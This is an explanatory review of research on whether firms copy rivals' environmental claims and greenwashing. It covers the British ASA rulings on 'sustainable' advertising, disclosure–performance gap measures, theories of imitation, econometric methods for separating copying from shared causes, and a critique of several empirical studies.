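# Peer Effects and Competitive Mimicry in Corporate Environmental Claims

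## What does it mean for a firm to copy a rival's environmental claims?

Companies publish many claims about their effect on the environment in annual reports, stock-exchange filings and advertising, and those in the same industry often make similar ones. Economists and management scholars have studied how much of this similarity comes from copying. Some of this research concerns greenwashing, which means making a firm's environmental conduct seem better than it is through false, selective or vague claims. Firms may copy their rivals' exaggerations as well as their honest reports, and strong competition could plausibly either encourage exaggeration or help expose it.

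Between 18 and 30 June 2025, paid Google advertisements in Britain promoted Nike tennis shirts in "Sustainable Materials", "Sustainable" children's clothing from Lacoste and "Sustainable Style" from Superdry. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising, ruled against all three brands that December. In the Nike case, the ASA (2025) reasoned that shoppers would take the unqualified word to mean that the shirts did no harm to the environment over their whole life cycle, and Nike had no evidence for that. The shirts did contain at least 75% recycled material. Lacoste showed the ASA that the footprint of the raw materials in its children's range had fallen by 19% in three years, and Superdry told the ASA that 64% of the items it bought in contained some sustainably sourced material. All three brands used the same word to make an unqualified claim based on a limited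 fact.

The rulings contain no evidence on whether one brand copied another. All three sell clothes to people who may well search for that word. Nike pointed out that Google allows 30 characters for a headline and 90 for the text below it, which leaves little room for qualifications. The ASA found the advertisements with software that surveys whole sectors, as part of an inquiry into environmental claims in fashion, so it was likely to find several similar ones.

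A peer effect is a change in one firm's behaviour caused by the behaviour of comparable firms, rather than by something that affects them all. Whether there was a peer effect on Superdry's advertisement depends on whether Superdry would have written it differently if Nike and Lacoste had made no environmental claims, not on how similar the advertisements look. Copying is hard to prove because researchers can rarely observe what a firm would have done otherwise.

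### Saying and doing

Disclosure is what a firm says about its environmental conduct in reports, filings and advertising. Environmental performance is what the firm does, which researchers measure by emissions, violations or outside ratings. In *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, Delmas and Burbano (2011) classify firms as "green" or "brown" by their performance, and as "vocal" or "silent" by whether they talk about that performance in positive terms. Greenwashers are the vocal brown firms. A vocal green firm becomes a greenwasher if its performance worsens, and a silent brown firm becomes one if it starts to talk. Delmas and Burbano concentrate on the second case because a company can change its publicity much faster than its factories.

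The scheme is perhaps too tidy for the clothing case, because Lacoste could show real improvement and still claimed too much. In Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash*, an economic model of the practice, a firm deceives by disclosing the good parts of its environmental record and leaving out the bad. A firm with a respectable record can do that as easily as a firm with a poor one.

Most statistical work needs a number, and the usual one is the disclosure–performance gap. Researchers take a disclosure score and a performance score for each firm and put both on a common scale. To do this they subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the average. Then they subtract one result from the other:

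gap = (disclosure − average disclosure) ÷ standard deviation of disclosure − (performance − average performance) ÷ standard deviation of performance

A positive gap means that the firm ranks higher on what it says than on what it does. *"Supervision" or "Collusion"* (2025), a study of Chinese listed companies, measures what firms "say" with Bloomberg's disclosure score and what they "do" with a rating from the Chinese agency Huazheng. Both are ESG scores, which cover social and governance matters as well as environmental ones. Yu, Luu and Chen (2020), in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*, built "peer-relative" scores of this kind for 1,925 large firms in many countries.

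Alder and Birch are two invented cement makers. In their industry the average disclosure score is 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the average performance score is 60 with a standard deviation of 8.

| Firm | Disclosure | Standardised | Performance | Standardised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 55 | +1.5 | 52 | −1.0 | +2.5 |
| Birch | 35 | −0.5 | 64 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

Alder talks more and pollutes more than most cement makers, so it looks like a greenwasher, while Birch looks modest. Now suppose that every cement maker hires better copywriters, and all the disclosure scores rise by 20 points the next year without any change to the kilns. Alder's score is now 75, but the average is 60, so Alder is still 1.5 standard deviations above it and its gap is still +2.5. Birch's is still −1.0. The industry's average gap is also still zero, because deviations from an average always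 sum to zero. The measure therefore does not detect that the whole industry has exaggerated more.

How much this matters depends on the group over which researchers standardise. If they standardise across all industries in a given year, the cement makers' average can rise relative to steel or retail, but an increase in exaggeration across the whole economy would still not show up. If they pool several years, the average can change from year to year. Pooling the two years in the example gives an average disclosure score of 50 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, and the cement industry's average gap then rises from −0.71 to +0.71. Papers that use the gap therefore need to state the group used, and if a paper does not, readers have reason to be wary of any claim that greenwashing is rising or falling overall.

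Standardising within each industry and year also creates a problem for studying peer effects, because the gaps within an industry then sum to zero. The average gap of a firm's rivals therefore equals the firm's own gap with the sign reversed, divided by the number of rivals. In an industry of eleven firms, a firm at +2.5 must have rivals who average −0.25. A researcher using this method could never find a firm's gap rising together with its rivals' average in the same year, even if all the firms were copying each other. Standardising across a wider group loosens this constraint.

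Yu, Luu and Chen look for firms that disclose a lot of data and perform poorly. A company that published complete and accurate figures for its very high emissions would also fit that description and get a large positive gap, although it had misled nobody. The gap is at best a sign that greenwashing may be present. Researchers still use it because they can compute it for thousands of firms from scores that rating agencies already publish, without reading any advertisements.

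### Why a firm would copy

Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, sort theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based imitation, a firm follows others because it thinks they have better information. In rivalry-based imitation, it follows them to avoid falling behind or to limit competition between them.

A precise version of the information-based account is what economists call an information cascade. Suppose that cement makers decide one after another whether to advertise "low-carbon" cement, and that each has done market research it knows could be wrong. Alder's research is encouraging, so Alder makes the claim. Birch sees this, has encouraging research of its own and follows. A third firm's research is discouraging, but it infers from the other two firms' claims that both had favourable results. Two favourable results outweigh one unfavourable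 one, so it makes the claim too. Every later firm is in the same position as the third and does the same. The whole industry ends up making a claim that rests on two firms' market research, and the later firms' doubts never come to light.

In *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, an earlier paper on new drinks in Japan, Asaba and Lieberman (1999) argue that firms treat the moves of large companies as better information. If so, smaller firms should copy larger ones. Copying should be most common when a practice is new and nobody knows how customers or regulators will respond. It should also stop when firms get better information. A public ruling that the word "sustainable" misleads shoppers is better evidence than anything a firm can infer from what Nike is doing, so a firm that copied for information should drop the word when it hears of the ruling.

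*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild, 1996) distinguishes three reasons for copying a practice: many organisations have it, organisations with certain traits have it, or it seems to have worked for those that have it. With environmental claims, results are presumably the hardest of these to judge, because a firm can see a rival's advertisement but usually not its effect on sales.

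In rivalry-based imitation, a firm matches a rival's move to protect its relative position, even if the rival has no better information. Asaba and Lieberman take this argument from Knickerbocker's 1973 work on American companies investing abroad. Firms that make the same move gain or lose together, while a firm that acts differently risks falling behind. A marketing director might therefore use "low-carbon" because a competitor does, even while privately thinking the phrase is empty. Matching can also soften competition. Once every brand calls its shirts sustainable, the word gives none of them an advantage, and none has to compete by making a greener shirt.

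If rivalry drives the copying, the firms that copy each other should be similar in size and resources and compete for the same customers. The copying should be quick, and it can continue after everyone has learned what the claim is worth. Asaba and Lieberman tested the rivalry explanation against the information explanation among drinks makers. They counted the products that other firms had launched in the previous six months, and asked whether a firm's own launches followed those of the five largest companies, which would favour information, or those of companies in its own size bracket, which would favour rivalry. They also looked at firms that had entered from the same original industry, such as brewing or dairy, but conceded that copying among these firms fits both explanations, since they compete closely and also see the world in similar ways. The same ambiguity applies to any study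 that finds firms copying others in their own industry.

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), asked why organisations in an established field become so similar even as their managers try to change them. They called this process isomorphism and described three forms. In mimetic isomorphism, an organisation that is unsure of its goals, or how to reach them, copies others that seem legitimate. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by bodies that organisations depend on, above all the state. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, as when sustainability managers learn the same methods on the same courses and take them from one employer to the next.

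Only the mimetic form is a peer effect, but coercion can produce the same uniformity, as the case of Europe's airlines shows. In 2024 the European Commission and national consumer authorities challenged airlines over claims that passengers could pay extra to offset a flight's carbon dioxide through climate projects or sustainable fuels. BEUC (2025), the European consumer organisation whose complaint began the case, announced in November 2025 that 21 airlines had agreed to stop making misleading claims. *Twenty-one European airlines agree to modify their practices regarding environmental claims* (Neytendastofa, 2025), published by Iceland's consumer agency, lists Air France, KLM, Lufthansa and easyJet among them. If those airlines now settle on similar, more careful wording, a researcher who had only the advertisements could easily mistake it for imitation. Coercion predicts that firms under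 the same authority will change at about the same time, whoever their rivals are. The normative account predicts resemblance among firms that share training, consultants or staff, even if they sell different things.

Mimetic isomorphism is similar to information-based imitation, and Asaba and Lieberman class it as such because copying saves a firm from searching for its own answer. But the two do not match exactly, because a manager may copy respected firms to avoid blame. Asaba and Lieberman remark that companies seldom fire managers for a mistake that rival firms also made. A manager with this motive has no reason to stop on learning that a claim does not work, as long as the respected firms keep making it, whereas one who copies for information would stop.

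Delmas and Burbano applied this thinking to greenwashing. They identify drivers outside the firm, inside the organisation, and in the psychology of individual managers. Competitors are an outside driver, as are consumers and investors, but Delmas and Burbano treat weak regulation as the main one. The US Federal Trade Commission brought 37 cases over environmental claims between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. When enforcement is this weak, a brown firm that sees positive claims spreading among its competitors becomes more likely to make them too. Their example is the bank UBS, which adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that it lagged behind its competitors in public commitments.

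Delmas and Burbano's short passage on competitors combines two accounts of why firms copy each other. In the mimetic account, organisations model themselves on more legitimate or successful ones, while in the rivalry account, firms fear falling behind. The UBS story fits the rivalry account, but it describes a bank changing its policy, and the change may have been entirely sincere. The passage therefore offers a reason to expect greenwashing to spread between competitors, which others would have to test.

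### How researchers measure competition

Testing it requires a measure of product market competition, or how strongly firms compete for the same customers. The most common measure is concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold most of the market. Asaba and Lieberman use the combined market share of the five largest firms. Many economists prefer the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' shares. Four firms with a quarter of the market each give an index of 0.25, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. The five-firm share is 100% in both markets, so it does not distinguish them. Researchers usually interpret a low index as a sign of strong competition.

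Other measures are based on how similar the firms' products are. Asaba and Lieberman write each firm's product line as a list of ones and zeros, one entry per type of drink, and compute the cosine of the angle between two lists. Scores range from 0 for lines with nothing in common to 1 for identical lines. Two firms that each sell four types of drink, two of them shared, score 0.5. For larger samples, researchers compare the wording of product descriptions in companies' annual filings. Import exposure, the share of domestic sales that goes to foreign producers, captures pressure from sellers that a count of domestic firms would omit.

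Researchers can use such a measure to study why firms copy. If firms copy to keep up with rivals, they should copy more where competition is stronger. Machokoto and colleagues test this in their study of whether firms copy each other's research spending, using several measures of competition to sort firms into high- and low-competition groups.

Heavier copying in concentrated industries could count as evidence for or against rivalry-based imitation. A market with three sellers is classed as weakly competitive, yet those sellers can follow each other's every advertisement and have the most reason to match each other in the way Knickerbocker described. In a market with forty sellers, which is classed as fiercely competitive, a firm may hardly know which of the others to watch. Product similarity is a better guide to motive than concentration because it at least identifies the firms that a given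 company has reason to worry about.

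## How can researchers tell copying from a shared cause?

Researchers who know which rivals a company worries about still have to separate copying from shared causes. If Alder, Birch and the other cement makers all start publishing their carbon emissions in the same year, Birch may have copied Alder. Or they may all have been responding to a new law, or to customers or consultants they share.

Copying also runs in both directions. Alder and Birch watch each other, so researchers cannot tell from the companies' reports alone who influenced whom. The economist Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this to seeing a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell, even with more observations, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or both respond to something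 else. Manski calls this the reflection problem.

### The usual regression

Most studies start from a regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several other quantities at once. For environmental claims it looks like this:

firm's claims = α + β × (peers' average claims) + γ × (peers' average characteristics) + λ × (firm's own characteristics) + industry effect + year effect + error

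The claims might be measured by a disclosure score or the disclosure–performance gap. The peers' average excludes the firm itself, and the characteristics include size and profitability. If β is 0.5, a ten-point rise in the peers' average raises the firm's own score by five points. Leary and Roberts (2014) used this regression in *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?* to study how much American companies borrow, and corporate responsibility researchers have since adopted their approach.

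The coefficient γ measures how a firm responds to things about its peers other than their claims. For example, Alder might react to Birch's new kiln and lower costs but ignore Birch's report. Leary and Roberts count both kinds of response as peer effects, but only β measures the copying of claims.

β can go wrong even when firms ignore one another, as in an example with four cement makers and four glass makers. A law makes the cement makers report their emissions, which adds 20 points to each of their disclosure scores.

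| Firm | Industry | Score | Average of its three peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Cement | 62 | 59.3 |
| Birch | Cement | 58 | 60.7 |
| Cedar | Cement | 61 | 59.7 |
| Elm | Cement | 59 | 60.3 |
| Flint | Glass | 42 | 39.3 |
| Garnet | Glass | 38 | 40.7 |
| Jasper | Glass | 41 | 39.7 |
| Quartz | Glass | 39 | 40.3 |

A researcher who regresses the scores on the peer averages alone gets a β of 0.99, which looks like almost perfect copying, although the true value is zero.

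Knowing about the law does not fully solve the problem. Suppose instead that the law adds only 10 points directly, and that each cement maker also matches half of any rise among its peers. The first 10 points lead to another 5, then 2.5, and so on, until every firm has gained 20. The industry average is 60 in both cases. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1993, gives the general result. When members of a group respond to its average, that average equals the effect of their own circumstances divided by (1 − β), where β is the strength of their response (one half in this example). Researchers observe the result of this division, which many pairs of numbers could produce.

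The difference matters to a regulator. If the regulator persuaded only Alder to report, the other cement makers would do nothing under a shared cause but would partly follow under copying.

### Fixed effects and lags

The industry and year effects in the regression, known as fixed effects, are the simplest defence against mistaking a shared cause for copying. An industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, such as cement makers always reporting more than retailers. A year effect removes changes that affect all firms equally. Even together, they don't remove a shared cause that affects one industry in a particular year, as the cement law did.

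Adding a separate effect for every industry in every year accounts for the law, but it makes the estimate useless when a firm's peers are all the other firms in its industry. As with gaps standardised within each industry and year, if a firm is above the average, its peers' average must be below it. In the example, the regression gives a β of exactly −3, the negative of the number of peers, whether or not any firm copies.

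*Peer Effects on ESG Disclosure* (2025), which covers 32,187 yearly observations of Chinese listed firms, averages the scores of the other firms in each industry and adds industry-by-year effects to check against shared conditions. If the peer groups and the effects use the same industry codes, an ordinary regression cannot provide that check, and a positive peer coefficient (β) would be a reason to look for a mistake.

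Researchers also try replacing peers' current claims with last year's. This rules out the simplest form of mutual influence, but firms often respond to a law gradually, so last year's industry average would predict this year's scores even without copying. Alves (2020) warns in *Social Networks and Corporate Social Responsibility* that a lag only moves the problem back a year.

### Shocks to a single firm

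A better approach is to find something that changes the peers' behaviour and has no other way of affecting the firm under study. Economists call this an instrument. Leary and Roberts considered events such as the accidental death of a chief executive, but these are rare and may affect rivals directly. They used share prices instead, in four steps:

1. For each firm, they estimated how its monthly returns moved with the whole market and with the other firms in its industry, using two to five years of past data.
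2. They used those estimates to predict the next year's returns. The part of the actual return that the prediction missed is the firm's own shock.
3. They averaged the shocks of each firm's peers and lagged the average by a year.
4. They isolated the part of the peers' borrowing that these shocks predicted, and asked whether the firm's own borrowing followed it.

If Birch's shares fall while the market and other cement shares hold steady, a law covering all cement makers is unlikely to have caused the fall. If Birch then changes its policy and Alder follows, copying becomes a much better explanation for Alder's change.

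Leary and Roberts studied 9,126 American companies between 1965 and 2008. The correlation between a firm's return and its industry's was 0.37 before the adjustment, and the correlation between the shocks was 0.02. They found that when peers' average debt, as a share of assets, rose by one standard deviation, a firm's own rose by about 10 percentage points. Smaller and less successful firms followed the leaders, but the leaders did not follow them, which fits information-based imitation. Copying also feeds back on the firm that moved first. They estimate that this feedback makes the effect of a change at one firm 71% larger in an industry of three firms and 8% larger in an industry of 26, though both figures are imprecise.

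The method assumes that the shocks change the peers' behaviour, which researchers can check, and that they affect the firm only through that behaviour, which researchers can't fully check. Leary and Roberts give the example of a company that launches a successful product, sees its shares rise and then issues new shares. A rival that also issues shares may be responding to the product rather than to the share issue. They found that firms' borrowing tracked changes in their peers' borrowing when the shocks were similar, but hardly tracked the shocks when the peers' borrowing was similar. This makes the product explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

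They also tried shocks to the peers' customers, using only customers that were in other industries and did not buy from the firm under study, and the effect remained. When they replaced those customers with random firms from the same industries 100 times, the typical effect was close to zero. But for the level of borrowing, more of these fake tests were statistically significant than the 5% expected by chance.

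The second assumption is harder to believe for environmental claims. The most relevant firm-specific news is often an accident or a scandal, and Leary and Roberts rejected the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill as an instrument because it changed the regulation and liabilities that other oil companies could expect. After such a spill, a rival might rewrite its environmental report because it fears regulators, regardless of what BP reports. *Peer Effects on ESG Disclosure* also relies on return shocks of this kind.

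### Peers of peers

Networks are another source of instruments. Suppose one of Alder's directors also sits on the board of a bank. A second bank competes with the first but has no connection to Alder. If the second bank adopts a new environmental policy, the first bank responds, and Alder then changes too, the influence probably reached Alder through the shared director. The second bank's behaviour can therefore serve as an instrument for the first bank's.

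This method requires peer groups that only partly overlap. It cannot work within a single industry code, because every peer of a firm's peers is also the firm's own peer.

Alves applied the idea to about 3,000 large American companies between 2001 and 2016, linking firms whose directors and executives had worked, studied or served in organisations together. For each firm, he used the industry rivals of its social contacts, excluding any that shared an industry, region or social tie with the firm. A rise of one standard deviation in the contacts' average score for corporate social responsibility (CSR) raised the score of an average firm by 16%. Such a rise in the contacts' average would be very large, because the average firm had 66 contacts and all their scores would have to rise.

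Because the peers here can come from other industries, Alves could add industry-by-year effects without forcing a negative estimate. The design still fails if the supposedly unconnected firms have some other link. A human rights scandal in the news could change policy at both ends of the chain, and people with similar politics may end up on each other's boards. Databases may also miss social ties, such as two directors who play golf together. Alves found no peer effect when he used randomly generated networks, but conceded that no instrument of this type removes every doubt.

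### Close votes

Shareholders of American companies can propose environmental and social policies and vote on them at annual meetings. In May 2010 a proposal on carbon dioxide emissions at Massey Energy, a coal company, failed with 45.6% of the vote, and one on greenhouse gases at the power company IDACORP passed with 51.2%. Cao, Liang and Zhan's *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* compares what companies did after proposals like these passed or failed at a rival.

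Companies that win 80% support for a green policy surely differ from those that win 10%, and so may their rivals. But chance largely decides between 49.9% and 50.1%. A regression discontinuity design uses this near-random assignment:

rival's later CSR score = α + β × (vote share − 50%) + ρ × (1 if the proposal passed, 0 if it failed) + error

Here β allows for scores that change smoothly with support and does not measure copying, while ρ measures any sudden jump at 50%. Cao and colleagues found such a jump. A new law should not cause it, because the law would affect the rivals of narrow winners and narrow losers alike.

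The design assumes that nobody can push a close vote past 50%. A board that expects a close result might lobby its large shareholders, which would make narrow failures unusually common. Cao and colleagues found no significant break in the distribution of votes at 50% (p = 0.16). Near the threshold, the two groups of rivals were also similar before the vote in size, profitability and earlier CSR scores. False thresholds such as 45% and 55% produced no jump.

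Some of these votes were not very close, however. The main estimate uses results up to 15.6 percentage points from the threshold, or roughly 34% to 66%, so it depends on the straight line fitting well over that range. Cao and colleagues repeated the test with half the range and still found an effect. The full sample has 38,630 observations of rivals, but only 135 separate votes fall within the main range. The votes are also not binding, so some winning proposals were never carried out. A rival's board may act because it fears a similar proposal from its own shareholders, which is a response to the vote rather than imitation of a claim.

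### Who counts as a peer

All of these designs need a list of peers. Manski proved that researchers who do not already know whom people compare themselves with cannot discover it from those people's behaviour.

Researchers usually identify a company's peers by official industry codes, which group companies largely by how they produce things. These groupings can be crude. In 1997 the American code for computer-related business services covered more than 600 listed companies, including makers of video games and hospital software. Disney and Pixar had different codes when they merged in 2006, although both made films.

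Hoberg and Phillips (2016), in *Text-Based Network Industries and Endogenous Product Differentiation*, built peer groups from the product descriptions that American listed companies must file each year. They kept the nouns and proper names but dropped place names and any word that appeared in more than a quarter of the filings. They then scored how much each pair of companies' vocabulary overlapped, using the cosine measure that Asaba and Lieberman used for drinks. Pairs that score above about 0.21 count as peers, a cut-off that yields the same share of peer pairs as three-digit industry codes.

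Each company gets its own list of peers, which changes every year. If A scores 0.25 with B and 0.27 with C, but B and C score only 0.17 with each other, then B and C are both peers of A but not of each other. Network designs need these peers of peers, and industry codes cannot represent them. When Hoberg and Phillips compared both methods with the rivals that companies named themselves, the text-based groups matched 52.5% and the three-digit industry codes 47.1%. The gain is modest, and both methods miss many of the rivals that managers have in mind.

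When researchers use these groups to study environmental claims, copying can itself turn two firms into peers. If Alder and Birch both start to describe their product as "low-carbon cement", their descriptions become more alike, which could place them in the same group. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the groups in a year before the claims appeared. Cao and colleagues used text-based peers and confirmed their results with industry codes, while *Peer Effects on ESG Disclosure* used only industry codes for lack of data on product similarity.

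### A checklist for peer-effect studies

- Did the researchers choose the peers for a reason unrelated to the claims, and does the result survive another sensible choice?
- What could have hit these firms together in that year? Separate industry and year effects will not remove it.
- If there is an instrument, does it clearly move the peers' claims? A common rule of thumb asks for an F-statistic, a measure of that strength, above 10. By what other route could it reach the firm?
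- How many separate events produced the result? Thousands of company records may depend on a hundred or so votes.
- Did the researchers try fake peers or fake thresholds, and did the effect disappear?
- Who produced the scores? A rating agency that changes its method for one industry moves every score in it at once, and that can look just like copying.

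## Do firms copy their rivals' environmental reports?

Companies in the same industry publish similar environmental reports, and in several countries these reports have become more similar over time. Researchers usually attribute this to imitation, but most of their evidence is correlational. Few studies have stronger evidence, such as from a close shareholder vote or a shock to a single firm.

### Reports that grow more alike

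Aerts, Cormier and Magnan (2006), in *Intra-industry imitation in corporate environmental reporting*, looked for copying among companies in Canada, France and Germany. A 2003 working-paper version, *Intra-industry imitation in corporate environmental disclosure*, describes the method for the study, which covered six years. Using a fixed list of items that a report might contain, the researchers compared how much firms disclosed about each item and whether firms gave figures or only descriptions. They then calculated how similar the reports were within each country, industry and year.

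The more alike the reports in a group were, the more alike they tended to become in the next period. This pattern held after Aerts and colleagues allowed for economic influences on the firms, and it was weaker for companies with more media exposure. It was stronger for figures and sums of money than for descriptive passages. That difference is a little surprising, because vague prose is the easiest thing to copy, but regulators and accountants tend to ask for figures, so firms could converge on them without reading each other's reports.

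A law that companies obeyed only gradually would produce the same pattern. Similarity can also rise simply because firms report more. Suppose Alder and Birch each pick items from the list at random, without looking at the other's report. If each covers half the list, they will agree on about half the items, counting those that both cover and those that both leave out. If each covers 90%, they will agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). More and more companies took up environmental reporting in the 1990s, so any index that counts matching items needs a correction for the total amount disclosed.

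The differences between countries are better evidence of copying. The pattern was stronger in Canada than in France or Germany. Cormier and Magnan (2019) found the same in a later study of CSR reports and share prices in those three countries, and thought this was probably because Canadian firms faced less pressure from the law and the professions. If rules alone explained convergence, it should have been strongest where the rules were heaviest. But the working paper links the Canadian result to an older tradition of environmental reporting, and three countries are too few to tell which explanation is right. Canadian firms also faced rules, and *Normativity in Environmental Reporting* (2018) examines how both French and Canadian companies changed their reports in response to new requirements.

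Cormier and Magnan also found that part of the link between a company's CSR performance and its stock-market value was explained by how closely its reports resembled those of other companies in its industry and country. This effect was stronger for environmental reports than for social ones. If investors reward a conventional report, a firm has reason to write one even if it learns nothing from its rivals.

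Companies seem to copy some topics more than others. Cormier and Gomez-Gutierrez (2018), in *On the search for mimetic patterns in environmental disclosure*, again studied Canada, France and Germany, and found that imitation on particular topics varied with the country and with how environmentally sensitive the industry was. They attribute this to "institutionalised myths", meaning shared beliefs about what a respectable report contains, which may have little to do with how a firm treats the environment. Reports were more closely tied to performance when the media questioned a firm's credibility. Local myths would produce this variation between countries and industries, but so would local regulation. If one country regulates water pollution heavily, its companies will probably all write about water.

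Later research followed firms in six countries and measured imitation as the change in similarity from one period to the next. It compared each firm with four groups: the whole sample, its industry across all six countries, its own country, and its industry within that country. Firms' similarity to companies in other countries and industries increased more than their similarity to those in their own. This casts doubt on the idea that companies mainly copy their direct competitors.

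The six-country research also found less imitation in groups whose reports were already similar, which looks like the opposite of what Aerts and colleagues found. The upper limit on similarity may explain both six-country results. If cement makers' reports already match on 90% of items, that figure can rise by only ten percentage points, whereas a 40% match between cement and retail reports can rise by 60. Firms may therefore appear to follow distant companies most because their reports were least alike to begin with.

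### Leaders, prize-winners and the average

In 2015 the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, on subjects from poverty to climate, and companies began to mention them in their reports. Zampone, García-Sánchez and Sannino (2023), in *Imitation is the sincerest form of institutionalization*, studied this reporting in 36 countries from 2015 to 2020. They compared how much a company wrote about the goals with three benchmarks in its industry: the average company, the largest company, and the average among companies that had won awards for sustainability. These benchmarks are close to Haunschild's three reasons for copying. The third fits because an award is at least a visible sign of success, even if it is a poor measure of sales.

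Company reporting rose with all three benchmarks, but their effects are hard to separate because the largest company is part of the average and may well have won an award too. The goals were also new in 2015. Some industries had an obvious use for them, and companies in those industries could have adopted them at the same time without copying one another.

Zampone and colleagues tested competition alongside imitation. Competitive pressure on its own was associated with more reporting on the goals, but the stronger the competition, the less a company's reporting rose with that of its peers. If rivalry drove imitation, reporting should follow peers more closely as competition increases. One possible reason for the opposite result is that companies in crowded markets use their reports to stand out.

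Research on climate risk in China also suggests that firms follow leaders. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Peer effect on climate risk information disclosure*, found that industry peers influenced what listed companies disclosed about those risks. They distinguished active imitation, in which a firm weighs costs and benefits, from passive imitation under institutional pressure. Shuang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Action*, also found a positive peer effect in data from 2008 to 2022. In their account, firms first watch industry leaders and then imitate their peers because of social norms, difficulty in raising money and managers' concern for their reputations.

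The effect in Shuang and colleagues' study was stronger among heavy polluters, high-carbon industries and companies owned by the central government, and weaker in high-tech industries. These differences fit copying, but they would also appear without it, because heavy polluters and central state companies are the firms that Chinese officials have most reason, and most power, to press for disclosure. A study that finds its strongest peer effects among such firms needs especially good evidence that they were not all following the same government instruction.

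*Institutional pressures and ESG disclosure similarity* (Cannizzaro, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that firms were more likely to follow something like the average in their industry than the best practice of the industry's top companies. This may be compatible with the evidence that firms copy industry leaders, since a company might take its topics from the leader and still write no more about them than its peers do. To tell whether firms follow the leader or the average, researchers would need industries in which the two moved in opposite directions.

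### A large sample of Chinese ratings

*Peer Effects on ESG Disclosure*, which covers Chinese listed firms from 2010 to 2021, has a much larger sample than most studies of report contents. But its main outcome is the firms' Huazheng ESG rating, which runs from 1 to 8 and averages 4.14 in the sample, not the contents of their reports. *"Supervision" or "Collusion"* uses a rating from the same agency to measure what companies do rather than what they say. A company whose rating rises along with its peers' may have changed its report, its factories or neither.

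With fixed effects for firm and year, a one-point rise in the average rating of a firm's peers went with a rise of roughly 0.14 points in its own. The appendix to *Peer Effects on ESG Disclosure* gives this coefficient for several groups of firms:

| Group | Peer coefficient |
|---|---|
| State-owned | 0.155 |
| Private | 0.125 |
| Large | 0.143 |
| Small | 0.138 |
| Growing | 0.141 |
| Mature | 0.139 |
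| Declining | 0.145 |
| Eastern China | 0.146 |
| Central China | 0.153 |
| Western China | 0.090 |

These numbers do not support all of the study's conclusions. It concludes that small firms imitate more than large ones, but their coefficient is slightly lower, and the difference is well within the margin of error. It also describes growing firms as the most responsive, although declining firms have the highest figure of the three groups. State-owned companies imitate more than private ones, by a gap too large to put down to chance. However, *Peer effects of corporate ESG practice*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, found stronger peer effects among companies not owned by the state, using data on Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2022. That paper studied ESG practice and allowed for disagreement between rating agencies, which may explain some of the difference.

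The robustness checks raise more serious doubts. Adding a separate effect for every industry in every year cut the coefficient to 0.069. If those effects used the same industry codes as the peer groups, the coefficient should have been negative, as in the cement and glass example. Another check grouped firms by their environmental, social and governance scores instead of by industry, and the coefficient rose to 0.618. Grouping by score puts similar firms together, so the coefficient would be high even if no firm copied another.

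A further check replaced the Huazheng ratings with Bloomberg's scores, which other researchers use to measure disclosure. The evidence for a peer effect was weakest with these scores, the measure closest to what companies publish. The effect was significant only at the 10% level, in a smaller sample.

The test that used share-price shocks to a firm's peers produced an even worse result for the study. The shocks predicted the peers' ratings well enough, with F-statistics of about 28 and 35, but the estimated peer effect was negative and significant at the 5% level. Taken at face value, this means that when the shocks raised the peers' ratings, the firm's own rating fell. *Peer Effects on ESG Disclosure* presents this as support for its main result. Unless the sign is a misprint, the study's best test for ruling out shared causes contradicts that result, and the size of the sample doesn't fix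 the problem.

The study also reports stronger peer effects in more competitive industries, which conflicts with Zampone and colleagues' result. Its coefficient on the interaction between peers' ratings and the Herfindahl index is −0.171. If the index runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a rise from 0.25 (four equal sellers) to 0.52 would lower the peer coefficient by about 0.05, roughly a third of its usual size. But that estimate comes from the same doubtful regression. Zampone and colleagues at least studied what companies wrote, though their result is also a correlation. It seems too early to say whether competition makes companies copy each other's reports more or less.

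### Uncertainty

Both information-based imitation and mimetic isomorphism predict that firms copy more when they are unsure what to do, and the studies mostly agree. In the six-country research, uncertainty in a firm's home country was associated with more imitation of all four comparison groups. Wang and colleagues found that information uncertainty strengthened peer effects. In *Peer Effects on ESG Disclosure*, the link with peers' ratings was stronger when economic policy was uncertain, when a firm's own business conditions were volatile, and when outsiders knew less about the firm than its managers did.

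The prediction has passed several tests, but none was very demanding. Economic policy is often uncertain because a government is changing the rules, and firms in an industry may respond to the new rules together. That would strengthen the link between a firm and its peers in the same years when firms should copy more according to the theory. The finding about volatile business conditions is somewhat harder to explain away, since these conditions differ between firms in the same year, but it relies on the ratings regression.

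### How much comes from templates?

Many companies use published guidelines to write their reports. The best known come from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which began in 1999 and provides principles and lists of indicators to report on. *Building institutions based on information disclosure* (Brown, de Jong and Levy, 2009) describes how the GRI was partly meant to make reports more alike. If Alder and Birch both use the GRI list, their reports will cover the same subjects even if neither company has read the other's.

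De Villiers and Alexander (2014), in *The institutionalisation of corporate social responsibility reporting*, compared 18 Australian mining companies with 18 South African ones, using their annual reports and websites for 2007. They found no difference in the pattern of disclosure in 29 of 30 comparisons, even though the two countries had different social problems. Companies mentioned their own national laws and local communities, but within much the same structure. De Villiers and Alexander conclude that mining companies use the same templates worldwide, and that a report's pattern need not reflect the company's intentions or performance.

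With so few companies, though, a statistical test can miss a large difference. If nine of the 18 Australian companies and 15 of the 18 South African ones reported an item, a standard exact test would still not find a significant difference. The close resemblances that De Villiers and Alexander quote from individual reports are therefore an important part of their case.

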